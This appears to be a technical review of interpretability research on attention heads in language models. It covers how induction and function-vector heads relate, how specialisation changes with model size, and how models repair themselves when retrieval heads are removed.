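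The balance between the two kinds of head still depended on the design. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary model on both measures. They also removed 9% of heads and tracked the rise in prediction loss at each position in a text. The rise from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the rise from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became the larger of the two only in the grown and looped models. All three models processed the same 100 billion training tokens and had the same effective depth, so model size alone doesn't determine how much induction heads matter. Kapl and colleagues also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, but they changed the number of training tokens between sizes, and for the largest size the data and tokenizer as well. Their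 results therefore show that the split appears at several sizes, but not how it changes with size.

The two kinds of head can also do different parts of one task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept" induction heads in Llama models, which copy the meaning of a word, whereas ordinary induction heads copy the exact token. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while moving the outputs of concept heads changed its meaning. Removing either kind hurt translation, so ablation alone would have suggested that they do the same job. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also divides the function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers".

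### Heads that change jobs during training

Researchers have seen individual heads change jobs during training, rather than across model sizes. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the strongest heads through eight training snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

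Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how induction heads relate to function-vector heads. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and that heads stop performing it once the better mechanism develops. This fits the order in which the two mechanisms appear and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from a finished model. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. The second conjecture is that the same heads do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided among more functions. This would explain why the two scores are correlated, but it fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does severe damage. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see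 whether function-vector heads still form.

Function-vector scores don't rise with model size. They therefore don't support explaining the effect of size in the same way, with larger models further along in the shift from induction to function vectors.

Depth-grown models offer a more direct test, because each head in the finished network descends from a head in a shallower one. Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest induction heads in their 36-layer grown model back through every duplication to four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four already had strong induction behaviour before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them. The 12 strongest function-vector heads came from eight ancestors, and their function-vector behaviour developed later.

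In this model, most of the best induction heads kept the role of the heads they were copied from as the network became nine times as deep. The method favours that outcome because every copy starts with the same weights as the original. Kapl and colleagues also chose heads by their final scores, so the sample would not include a head that stopped doing induction along the way.

### The same job spread over more heads

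If a larger model has more heads that can do a job, removing any one of them should reduce performance less. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested this with ambiguous words. "Lamb" is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They used 504 such sentence pairs, for which people had rated how closely the two uses of the word were related. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, then tested how well these distances predicted the ratings. The share of the variation in ratings that the distances explained (R²) was 0.15 for Pythia 14M, 0.52 for Pythia 410M and 0.60 for Pythia 6.9B, the best model. The figure for agreement between people was 0.64.

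They then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. In the 410M model, they chose six heads in layers 1 to 6. They set the query and key matrices of the chosen heads to zero, so that the heads could no longer select tokens by content. As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

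In the 14M model, disabling the chosen heads lowered R² by 0.03 more than disabling the controls, a difference equal to about a fifth of the intact model's score. In the 410M model, the extra loss averaged about 0.001 across layers and was undetectable in the layer whose vectors best predicted the ratings. Rivière and Trott put the extra loss at about 30 times larger in the 14M model.

Some of that difference would arise even if the heads had identical roles. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so each is a smaller part of it. The effect was also measured at different distances from the disabled heads. The best layer in the 14M model is layer 3, where the disabled heads are. In the 410M model it is layer 24, at least 18 layers after them, and the damage was visible mainly in the first 12 layers. Later heads may supply the same information by another route, or the rest of the network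 may compensate through self-repair.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted how many heads do the same job in models of different sizes. Each test sequence contains filler, then two random tokens A and B, then more filler and A again, so a model that uses induction should predict B. For every head, Xu divided the attention from the second A to B by the attention the head gives an ordinary position. A head counts as strongly selective if this ratio is at least 50.

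| Model | Total heads | Strongly selective induction heads | Share of all heads | Accuracy of the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 6 | 4.2% | 16.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.05% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| OLMoE (1B active, 7B in total) | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Pythia 410M has more of these heads than the 124M model, but they are individually weaker. The highest ratio is 203 in the larger model and 681 in the smaller. Xu considered whether induction is diluted in the larger model, so that no set of heads does it well, or distributed over more heads. The ablations favour the second explanation. Accuracy in Pythia 410M fell from 3.7% to 0.85% with three heads removed, to 0.10% with eight removed, and to zero with all 11 removed.

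These accuracies are very low to begin with. On 2,000 test sequences, 3.7% is about 74 right answers, so the experiment measures the loss of a skill the model rarely shows on these artificial sequences. The 124M model got about 320 right. The two models also come from different developers, who trained them on different text.

The number of selective heads doesn't keep rising with model size. Pythia 1B has only three strongly selective heads, and among the Pythia models the count follows the total number of heads, not the number of parameters. The count also depends on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, six heads reach a ratio of 30 and 11 reach a ratio of 10, and accuracy fell to exactly zero only after Xu removed all 11. In OLMo 1B, two very selective heads accounted for nearly all of the effect.

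In one of Xu's controls for Pythia 1B, removing a random set of heads, matched by layer to the 11 induction heads, raised accuracy from about 4% to 36%. With eight more random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu tested several explanations, but none accounted for the improvement.

### Heads with broader jobs

In a small model, a head that seems to do something sophisticated may be following a simple rule. In Rivière and Trott's original sentences, the word that settles the meaning of the ambiguous noun always comes immediately before it, so a head that always attends to the previous word would appear to work out the noun's meaning. To test for this, they inserted a phrase between the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14M model, one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", and the other switched to the word just before the noun.

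They also changed the part of speech of the helpful word, so that a verb settled the meaning of a noun ("He swung the bat") or a noun settled the meaning of a verb ("The pond was drained"). In the 14M model, almost entirely separate sets of heads responded to the two kinds of sentence, and neither set overlapped much with the original heads. In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the helpful word through all of these changes. Heads 7 and 14 in layer 1, for example, did so both when the phrase was inserted and when the part of speech changed.

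Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has room for more abstract functions, but their evidence comes only from attention. They had no human ratings for the altered sentences, so they measured the effect of disabling heads only on the original sentences. Disabling the heads that attended most consistently had little effect on the larger model.

A head can also have a broad job because it does two unrelated things. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M attends to the first token of the text 287 times as much as to an ordinary position. Many heads in larger models do this whatever the text contains, and researchers call the first token an attention sink. The same head has an induction ratio of 124, and when Xu removed it alone, induction accuracy fell by half. Its induction pattern matters for this task even though it is weaker than its attention to the first token.

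Heads like this can make a role seem to disappear as models grow. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were during training, then labelled each of the top 30 by its strongest attention pattern. This method found five induction heads in the 124M model, two in Pythia 160M and one in Pythia 410M. But measuring induction in every head, whatever its main pattern, found 11 in Pythia 410M. The apparent decline came largely from the method, which ranked most of the induction heads too low to examine and gave each head only one label.

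Some heads affect almost everything a model does. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls them universal heads and found them in five of the six Llama and Qwen models it examined, always in the first two layers. Removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general language tests. The damaged model often repeated itself, and on one set of programming problems it answered every question with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Such a head probably does basic processing that later layers need, so the drop in mathematics scores is little evidence that it specializes in mathematics.

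Two of the universal heads, 29 and 31 in the second layer, have the same numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the 1B model by pruning the 8B one, which would explain the match.

### Heads with narrower jobs

Other evidence suggests that heads in large models specialise by subject. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments on how models resolve conflicts between recalled facts and claims in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". They measured how much each head's output raised the logit of the copied word relative to that of the true one. They tested GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Pythia 6.9B on 10,000 prompts each.

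In GPT-2, the most influential heads favoured the same kind of word whatever the subject. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 always favoured the fact, and four others always favoured the copied word, though the strength of the effect depended on the kind of answer. In Pythia 6.9B, several heads had a large effect on some kinds of answer and almost none on others. Two of them, head 10 in layer 18 and head 5 in layer 24, favoured the copied word for some kinds of answer and the fact for others. Their average contributions over all the prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, so both heads would seem unimportant from the averages alone. The second head's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78, so it could still have a large effect on a single prompt.

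To test what the fact-favouring heads do, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying and recall gave the same answer, then strengthened the heads' attention to the stated answer. The models gave the right answer less often, although the change should have had little effect if the heads targeted falsehoods. When the heads' attention was ten times its normal strength, both models were right less than 70% of the time. The heads in both the small and the large model therefore suppress copying in general, as McDougall and colleagues had found for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small.

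The difference in specialisation is less certain. The two models come from different families, and each was tested on its own set of prompts, limited to facts it could already recall. The right answer was part of the subject's name in 62% of GPT-2's prompts and 29% of Pythia's. The researchers say that confirming the effect of size would require testing several sizes from one family. They measured only each head's direct contribution to the answer, and the effect of removing a head might not change sign even if its direct contribution does.

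These results are compatible with the ones on ambiguous words because Rivière and Trott measured where heads attend, while Campregher and colleagues measured what heads write. A head could attend to the relevant word in any grammatical position but write something useful only when the answer is a place or a language.

The clearest example of a job shared in smaller models comes from tests of hazardous knowledge. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause harm. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one or two heads dominated the results in all three subjects. Removing one of them lowered scores on both WMDP and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The average score on three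 other language tests barely changed. The researchers call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and found none in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers suggest that smaller models may rely on heads that handle the format of a question, and that heads for particular kinds of knowledge may emerge only in larger models. The evidence for format heads in the smaller models is good, but one of the three unaffected tests, ARC Challenge, also consists of multiple-choice questions, so the heads can't serve that format in general. There is much less evidence for knowledge heads in the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its candidate heads overlapped between subjects, and no method the researchers tried produced a large drop in performance. It might have specialised heads that back each other up, or no specialised heads for this knowledge at all. The smaller models are pruned descendants of the larger one,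 so the shared heads could be a result of pruning, which removes parts that duplicate their work.

### Does specialisation increase with size?

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* concludes that abilities are more localised in larger models, meaning that removing a few heads does more damage to one ability. To find those heads, the researchers removed many random combinations of heads, recorded the model's score each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. The table shows the percentage points lost after removing the top five heads for each ability, with programming tested on MBPP, a set of short coding problems.

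| Model | Total heads | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 32.7 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 30.1 | 32.6 |

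The damage from removing heads rose steadily with model size for programming in Llama and for rhyming in Qwen, but fell steadily for rhyming in Llama. Among the Qwen models, the smallest lost the most on programming and the middle one lost the most on mathematics. The swearing results varied by as much as 30 points between random seeds. Smaller models may start with lower scores and so have fewer points to lose.

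The number of heads removed is a better argument for localisation. Removing five heads damaged mathematics at least as much in Llama 3.1 8B as in Llama 3.2 1B, even though five heads are 0.5% of the larger model's heads and 1% of the smaller model's. Two heads account for most of the damage in the 8B model. Earlier work had linked both to arithmetic, finding that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. At least for mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B relies heavily on a few of its thousand heads.

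Even if heads change jobs as models grow, the share that are specialised might stay the same, though Xu accepts that this holds only within a family and a limited range of sizes. Xu reports that 17% to 19% of heads had a recognisable attention pattern in the 124M model, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. But Xu classified only the top-ranked 21% of heads in each model, so the share could not have been higher than that. A separate count, of heads whose induction ratio was above a noise threshold, gave about 18% in both Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but 26% in Pythia 1B and 5% in OLMo 1B.

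Models of the same size can also differ. Rivière and Trott studied nine copies of Pythia 14M, trained on the same data from different random starting points. They found that the head with the strongest attention to the helpful word was in layer 3 in about half the copies and in layer 4 in the others, though the copies learned to distinguish word meanings at almost the same point in training.

Xu found larger differences in six copies of a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers hardly changed accuracy. In another copy, removing four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. If the second copy had been a larger model, the comparison would have looked like evidence that retrieval moves to later layers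 as models grow. Among the size comparisons described here, only Pythia 14M has more than one training run.

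## Why can removing retrieval heads help a small model and hurt a large one?

Gupta and colleagues removed the strongest retrieval heads from six Pythia models. In each model, this took away about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name in the indirect-object task. The answer margin rose slightly in the three smaller models (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and fell by about half a logit in the three larger ones (2.8 to 12 billion).

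The removed heads push toward the right name at every size, so whether removing them helps or hurts depends on how the rest of the model changes once they are gone. Gupta and colleagues conclude that self-repair, the changes that offset the damage, weakens as models grow. Most of their experiments support this, but the evidence for the sign change itself is weaker, because in two of the three smaller models the sign change depends on how the model rescales its final vector.

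### Accounting for the lost margin

To trace where the lost support goes, Gupta and colleagues treat the margin as a sum. Each head or MLP makes a direct contribution a_i to it. Before applying the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the size of the vector. Gupta and colleagues keep this divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. The margin m is then

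m = Σ a_i + e

where e is whatever the contributions leave out under the fixed divisor.

They sort the heads and MLPs into three groups: the retrieval heads they remove, two copy-suppression heads, and everything else. If Δ is a quantity's value after the ablation minus its value before, the change in the margin is the sum of the changes in its parts:

Δm = Σ_removed Δa + Σ_suppression Δa + Σ_rest Δa + Δe

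The deficit D is the support that the removed heads no longer provide, so the first sum is −D. The second sum is the release R, which is positive when the copy-suppression heads subtract less than before. The third is the backup response B, the net change in everything else. The normalization term N is Δe, which arises mainly because removing heads changes the divisor. Harm H is the fall in the margin, −Δm, which gives

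H = D − R − B − N

This equation holds for any ablation because it only relabels the terms of a sum. When the total repair, R + B + N, exceeds D, harm is negative.

The table shows the results in logits on 2,000 held-out prompts. It splits the backup response B into the parts from attention heads and from MLPs.

| Pythia model | Deficit D | Release R | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization N | Harm H |
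|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | +0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | +0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | +0.581 |

In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads restored 0.583 logits, other heads 0.171 and the rescaling 0.120, while the MLPs took away 0.010. The total repair of 0.864 was 0.067 more than the model had lost. In the 12B model, the repair was only 0.270, and the remaining 0.581 of the loss reached the output.

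The small models repaired themselves in different ways. Copy suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model, but in the 1B and 1.4B models the two suppression heads restored almost nothing, and other attention heads made up for the whole loss. Repair was highest at 1B and dropped abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B, from 104% of the deficit to 46%.

These effects are modest. The intact 410M and 12B models both have margins of about 4.3, which makes the right name about 75 times as probable as the wrong one. After the ablation, this ratio is about 80 in the 410M model and 42 in the 12B model. The ablation changes the ratio by only 7% in the 410M model and 3% in the 1.4B model, so it is safer to say that removing the heads made no difference there. The only good example of removal helping is the 1B model, where the ratio rises by 25%. In the three larger models, the ratio clearly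 falls, by 38% to 44%.

### How copy suppression restores part of the margin

Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word the model is about to repeat. According to McDougall and colleagues, such a head finds the word because its query carries the model's current prediction and matches the key at the word's earlier position in the prompt.

They checked this in the weights of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. They built a query from the vector that makes the model predict a given token and compared it with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. They also calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to a token. For 85% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most.

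This mechanism repairs damage without detecting it, because removing the retrieval heads makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so the suppression head attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the "Mary" logit. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name-mover heads and measured the change in each later head's direct contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

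A suppression head can restore no more of the margin than it was already suppressing, an amount Gupta and colleagues call the standing suppression. This was about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, or 25% of the intact margin, and 0.2 logits in the 12B model, or 5%. Even if both suppression heads in the 12B model had stopped working, they would have restored less than a quarter of the deficit. After release, 27% of the deficit remained in the 410M model and about 90% in the 12B model.

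The split between release and backup depends on which heads count as copy-suppression heads. For the comparison across sizes, Gupta and colleagues used the two heads in each model whose weights best fit the pattern that McDougall and colleagues found. Those may not be the heads that oppose the right name on this task. Any other opposing head falls under "everything else", so if it opposes the name less after the ablation, the change counts as backup. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. The accounting can't show whether that head began to support the right name or stopped opposing it.

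### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The original study of the indirect-object task discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small. When the name movers were removed, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead. The study called these heads backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing name movers. Removing the three name movers changed the margin by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. When the researchers instead removed the name movers and held the backups they had identified at their normal output, the margin dropped sharply.

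To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed each candidate head once with the name movers present and once with them gone, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking did no better than chance when they instead removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depths and whose loss did similar damage. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

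McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies a name, suppression heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. When the name mover is removed, the suppression heads subtract less from the name's logit, and the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit. It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name hardly affected most of them, so they must rely on other information in that output.

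Gupta and colleagues found something similar in Pythia when they removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. Unlike the suppression heads, the backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the model's computation.

*The Hydra Effect* showed in 2023 that self-repair also happens in a larger model and on other tasks. It tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts that ask for a fact, resample-ablating a whole attention layer and measuring how each later layer's direct contribution changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less.

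Self-repair arose in this model even though it was trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They measured self-repair much as Gupta and colleagues later did, but used the correct token's logit instead of the answer margin. They found self-repair in models from Pythia 160M to Llama 7B, mostly in the later layers.

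The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Negative harm therefore isn't limited to retrieval heads in small Pythia models. Gupta and colleagues found that, on their task, it can remain after averaging over thousands of prompts.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that self-repair could be a side effect of how layers build up a prediction. Each layer may reduce the error left in the current prediction. If a head that would have copied a name is removed, the error it would have corrected remains, and a later head that can copy the name may do so instead.

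### The final rescaling can decide the sign

Part of the repair doesn't come from heads or neurons at all. The final divisor depends on the size of the residual stream, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every logit that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda give the change in the right token's logit, when nothing else responds, as

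change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.1 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is about −0.1, so removing the head raises the right answer's logit by about 0.1, even though the head supports that answer.

Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where no later head or MLP could compensate. On some tokens the right answer's logit rose even though the head had been contributing positively to it. They also measured S/S′ for another head in that layer, on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation. They estimate that rescaling offsets very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

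In the Pythia retrieval experiment, N is large enough to change the sign of the harm. Without N, harm would have been +0.053 logits instead of −0.067 in the 410M model, and almost exactly zero in the 1.4B model. Only the 1B model would still have done better without its retrieval heads (−0.181). At 410M, a fall of about 3% in the divisor is enough to produce the observed N.

Gupta and colleagues zeroed the heads' outputs, but Rushing and Nanda warn that zeroing can change the size of the residual stream more than other ablations do. They recommend using a different ablation or keeping the divisor fixed. Either change could turn the small negative harm at 410M into a small positive one, but would matter much less in the larger models, where N is at most 0.065 and harm is at least 0.476.

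### What happens when the other heads cannot respond

The accounting shows which contributions changed, but not whether those changes reduced the harm to the answer. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads again while fixing the outputs of selected heads at the answer position to their values in the intact model. If a head's response to the removal normally reduces the harm, blocking that response should increase it.

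For the backup heads, they chose the smallest set that supplied 90% of the positive response on the exploratory prompts. They held these heads fixed first on their own and then together with the two copy-suppression heads. Harm is in logits:

| Pythia model | Number of backup heads | Harm, all heads free | Harm, backups fixed | Harm, backups and suppressors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
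| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

With both groups held fixed, removing the retrieval heads harmed every model. In the 410M model, the harm reached 91% of the deficit. This is the best evidence that retrieval heads help at every size, and that the smaller models avoid harm only because other heads respond to the removal.

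In the 1B model, one kind of response to the removal can replace another. Other attention heads had restored 1.1 logits, nearly all from one backup head, yet holding that head fixed increased the harm by only 0.1 logits. Holding the suppression heads fixed as well increased it by another 0.94. The suppression heads probably suppressed less when the backup head couldn't respond, although they had barely responded when it could.

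The larger models still have backup heads that reduce the harm from removing retrieval heads. At 12B, holding 34 backups fixed increased the harm by 0.30 logits (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), about four times the net response of all the attention heads outside the two special groups. At 2.8B, holding backups fixed increased the harm by 0.84 logits, nine times the net response. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may change in ways that hurt the answer and cancel much of the backups' benefit, but they haven't tested this.

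When both groups were held fixed, the harm in the three largest models was greater than the original deficit. Removing the retrieval heads therefore also damages later computation, and the responses normally offset some of that damage. Gupta and colleagues' results support the conclusion that larger models recover less of the lost margin overall, but not the conclusion that they lack backup heads.

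### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in self-repair, the compensating components usually already respond to the signal in the intact model, and the ablation only changes the strength of that signal. On this account, they are usually not "backups" in the sense of components that do nothing until another one fails.

They tested this on their true-or-false task. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict. They set these neurons to several doses, from +1 (unchanged) to −1 (fully reversed), and measured how much each later component supported the right verdict. A component that switched on would contribute nothing until the signal fell far enough. One that responded all along would change steadily with the dose λ, following a straight line:

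E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution, own is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they helped more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. After fitting the lines at three doses, they predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

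A counterweight can look exactly like a dormant backup. Suppose a component has an invented own value of 0.4 and an invented slope of −0.4. In the intact model, λ is 1, so the two terms cancel and the component contributes nothing. With the signal removed, λ is 0 and the component contributes 0.4. A researcher who tested only these two conditions would conclude that the component had switched on.

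Ahmad and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. If the account is right, release and backup in Gupta and colleagues' equation differ mostly in name, since both come from responses that were present before the damage.

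The evidence is limited, though. Ahmad and colleagues used one main task, and chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might predict them as well as a line does. Their four main models are also similar in size, so the results can't explain why larger Pythia models repair less.

They found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This is probably because they replaced a neuron's value with one from the opposite statement instead of removing a head's output, and such a replacement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

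### The overshoot hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why small models have more suppression to release. To see how the answer margin develops, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer. In the four models up to 2.8B, the margin peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output.

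They call the excess an overshoot and suggest that smaller models form the answer too strongly, then correct it with later suppression. Larger models may have more specialised components that form the answer at about the right strength, so suppression heads have less to correct. Removing retrieval heads from a small model would then also remove the need for the correction.

To look for a link, Gupta and colleagues measured the overshoot and the standing suppression at several points in the training of four models. The two broadly rose and fell together. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but they didn't intervene in training, so something else could have caused both.

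The overshoot also depends on how one measures it. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name's logit with the average logit of all other tokens, instead of the wrong name's, the average curve peaked at the output in all six models. So in the later layers of the smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong name falls while its lead over the average token keeps growing. Some of the fall comes from rescaling the residual stream separately at each layer, so copy suppression can't account for all of it.

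Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't explain where the sign changes. The 2.8B model overshoots, yet removing its retrieval heads lowers its performance by 0.476 logits. The 1B and 1.4B models overshoot too, but their repair came mostly from attention heads outside the suppression group. The hypothesis fits the 410M model best, where release accounts for two-thirds of the repair.

### How general is the sign change?

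Whether removing retrieval heads helps or hurts the 410M model depends on how much damage the removal does. At a deficit of 0.5 logits before repair, the 410M model's margin rose by about 0.05, while the 12B model's fell by 0.38. Gupta and colleagues then removed ten retrieval heads from every model, which took away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits. Repair made up about 80% of the deficit at 410M and 29% at 12B, so the removal hurt even the smallest model. By the tenth head, the 410M model's suppression heads had released almost everything they could.

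Harm also stays positive when researchers compress the heads instead of removing them. Gupta and colleagues tested this because developers often quantize models, storing their weights at low precision to make them cheaper to run. They stored the weights of the strongest retrieval heads as 4-bit numbers, choosing the number of heads that brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits.

Larger models again repaired less, as the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model. Unlike removal, quantizing heads never helped, possibly because a quantized head still writes to the residual stream, and its rounding errors can disturb later components in ways that a missing head would not.

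In a separate test on the 410M model, deliberately rounding the weights badly reduced the direct contribution of ten heads by 1.70 logits but reduced the margin by only 0.54. A developer who looked only at the output would greatly underestimate the damage to those heads.

They also pruned half of all the heads in each model but kept the copy-suppression heads. In one condition, called "unlucky" pruning, they searched up to 200,000 random selections for the three that removed the most top retrieval heads. Repair in this condition was positive in every model and fell with size. With more typical selections, repair varied around zero with no steady trend, perhaps because pruning half the heads also removes many that would have compensated.

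Two other model families give partial support. Gupta and colleagues compared four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The sizes ranged from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The share of the deficit left after copy-suppression release rose with size and slightly exceeded 100% in the largest model, so its suppression heads were subtracting a little more than before. This comparison leaves out the backup response, so it doesn't show harm. Under quantization, harm in OPT rose from 41% of the deficit in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. Some of the damage was also repaired in Llama 3.1 8B, but that was the only size of Llama they tested.

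Their results for GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, show that suppression isn't the main source of repair in every model. The model's standing suppression was 0.41 logits, about 9% of the margin. When they removed ten retrieval heads, the total repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release and 0.51 from backup. With twenty or more heads removed, backup was at least twice as large as release. At the largest ablations, the model still preferred the right name on average, although without repair, losing the removed heads' contributions would have made it prefer the wrong one.

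The trend toward weaker repair therefore appears in two model families and under two kinds of damage, but the sign change occurs only in Pythia, for small to moderate ablations.

### Five induction heads in larger GPT-2 models

One result seems to contradict the claim that larger models are easier to damage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the indirect-object study) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models. GPT-2 small lost 60.8% of its ability to copy from earlier in the text, while GPT-2 medium lost 4.7% and GPT-2 large lost 3.6%.

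Wang measured copying with 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. A model can't predict the first copy but can predict the second by induction, so the loss on the first minus the loss on the second measures the gain from induction. Wang used mean ablation and reported the percentage of this gain that disappeared.

The heads came from a larger project to map a model's connections from its weights alone. For each pair of components, Wang calculated how well the directions that one writes to line up with the directions that a later one reads from. Grouping strongly connected heads produced communities, one of which contained most or all of the top induction heads in every model. Wang then removed three sets of heads from each model. The table shows the percentage of the copying gain that each ablation destroyed:

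| Model | Five induction heads | Size of community | Community without the five | Whole community | Random heads, same number as community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 30 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 47 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
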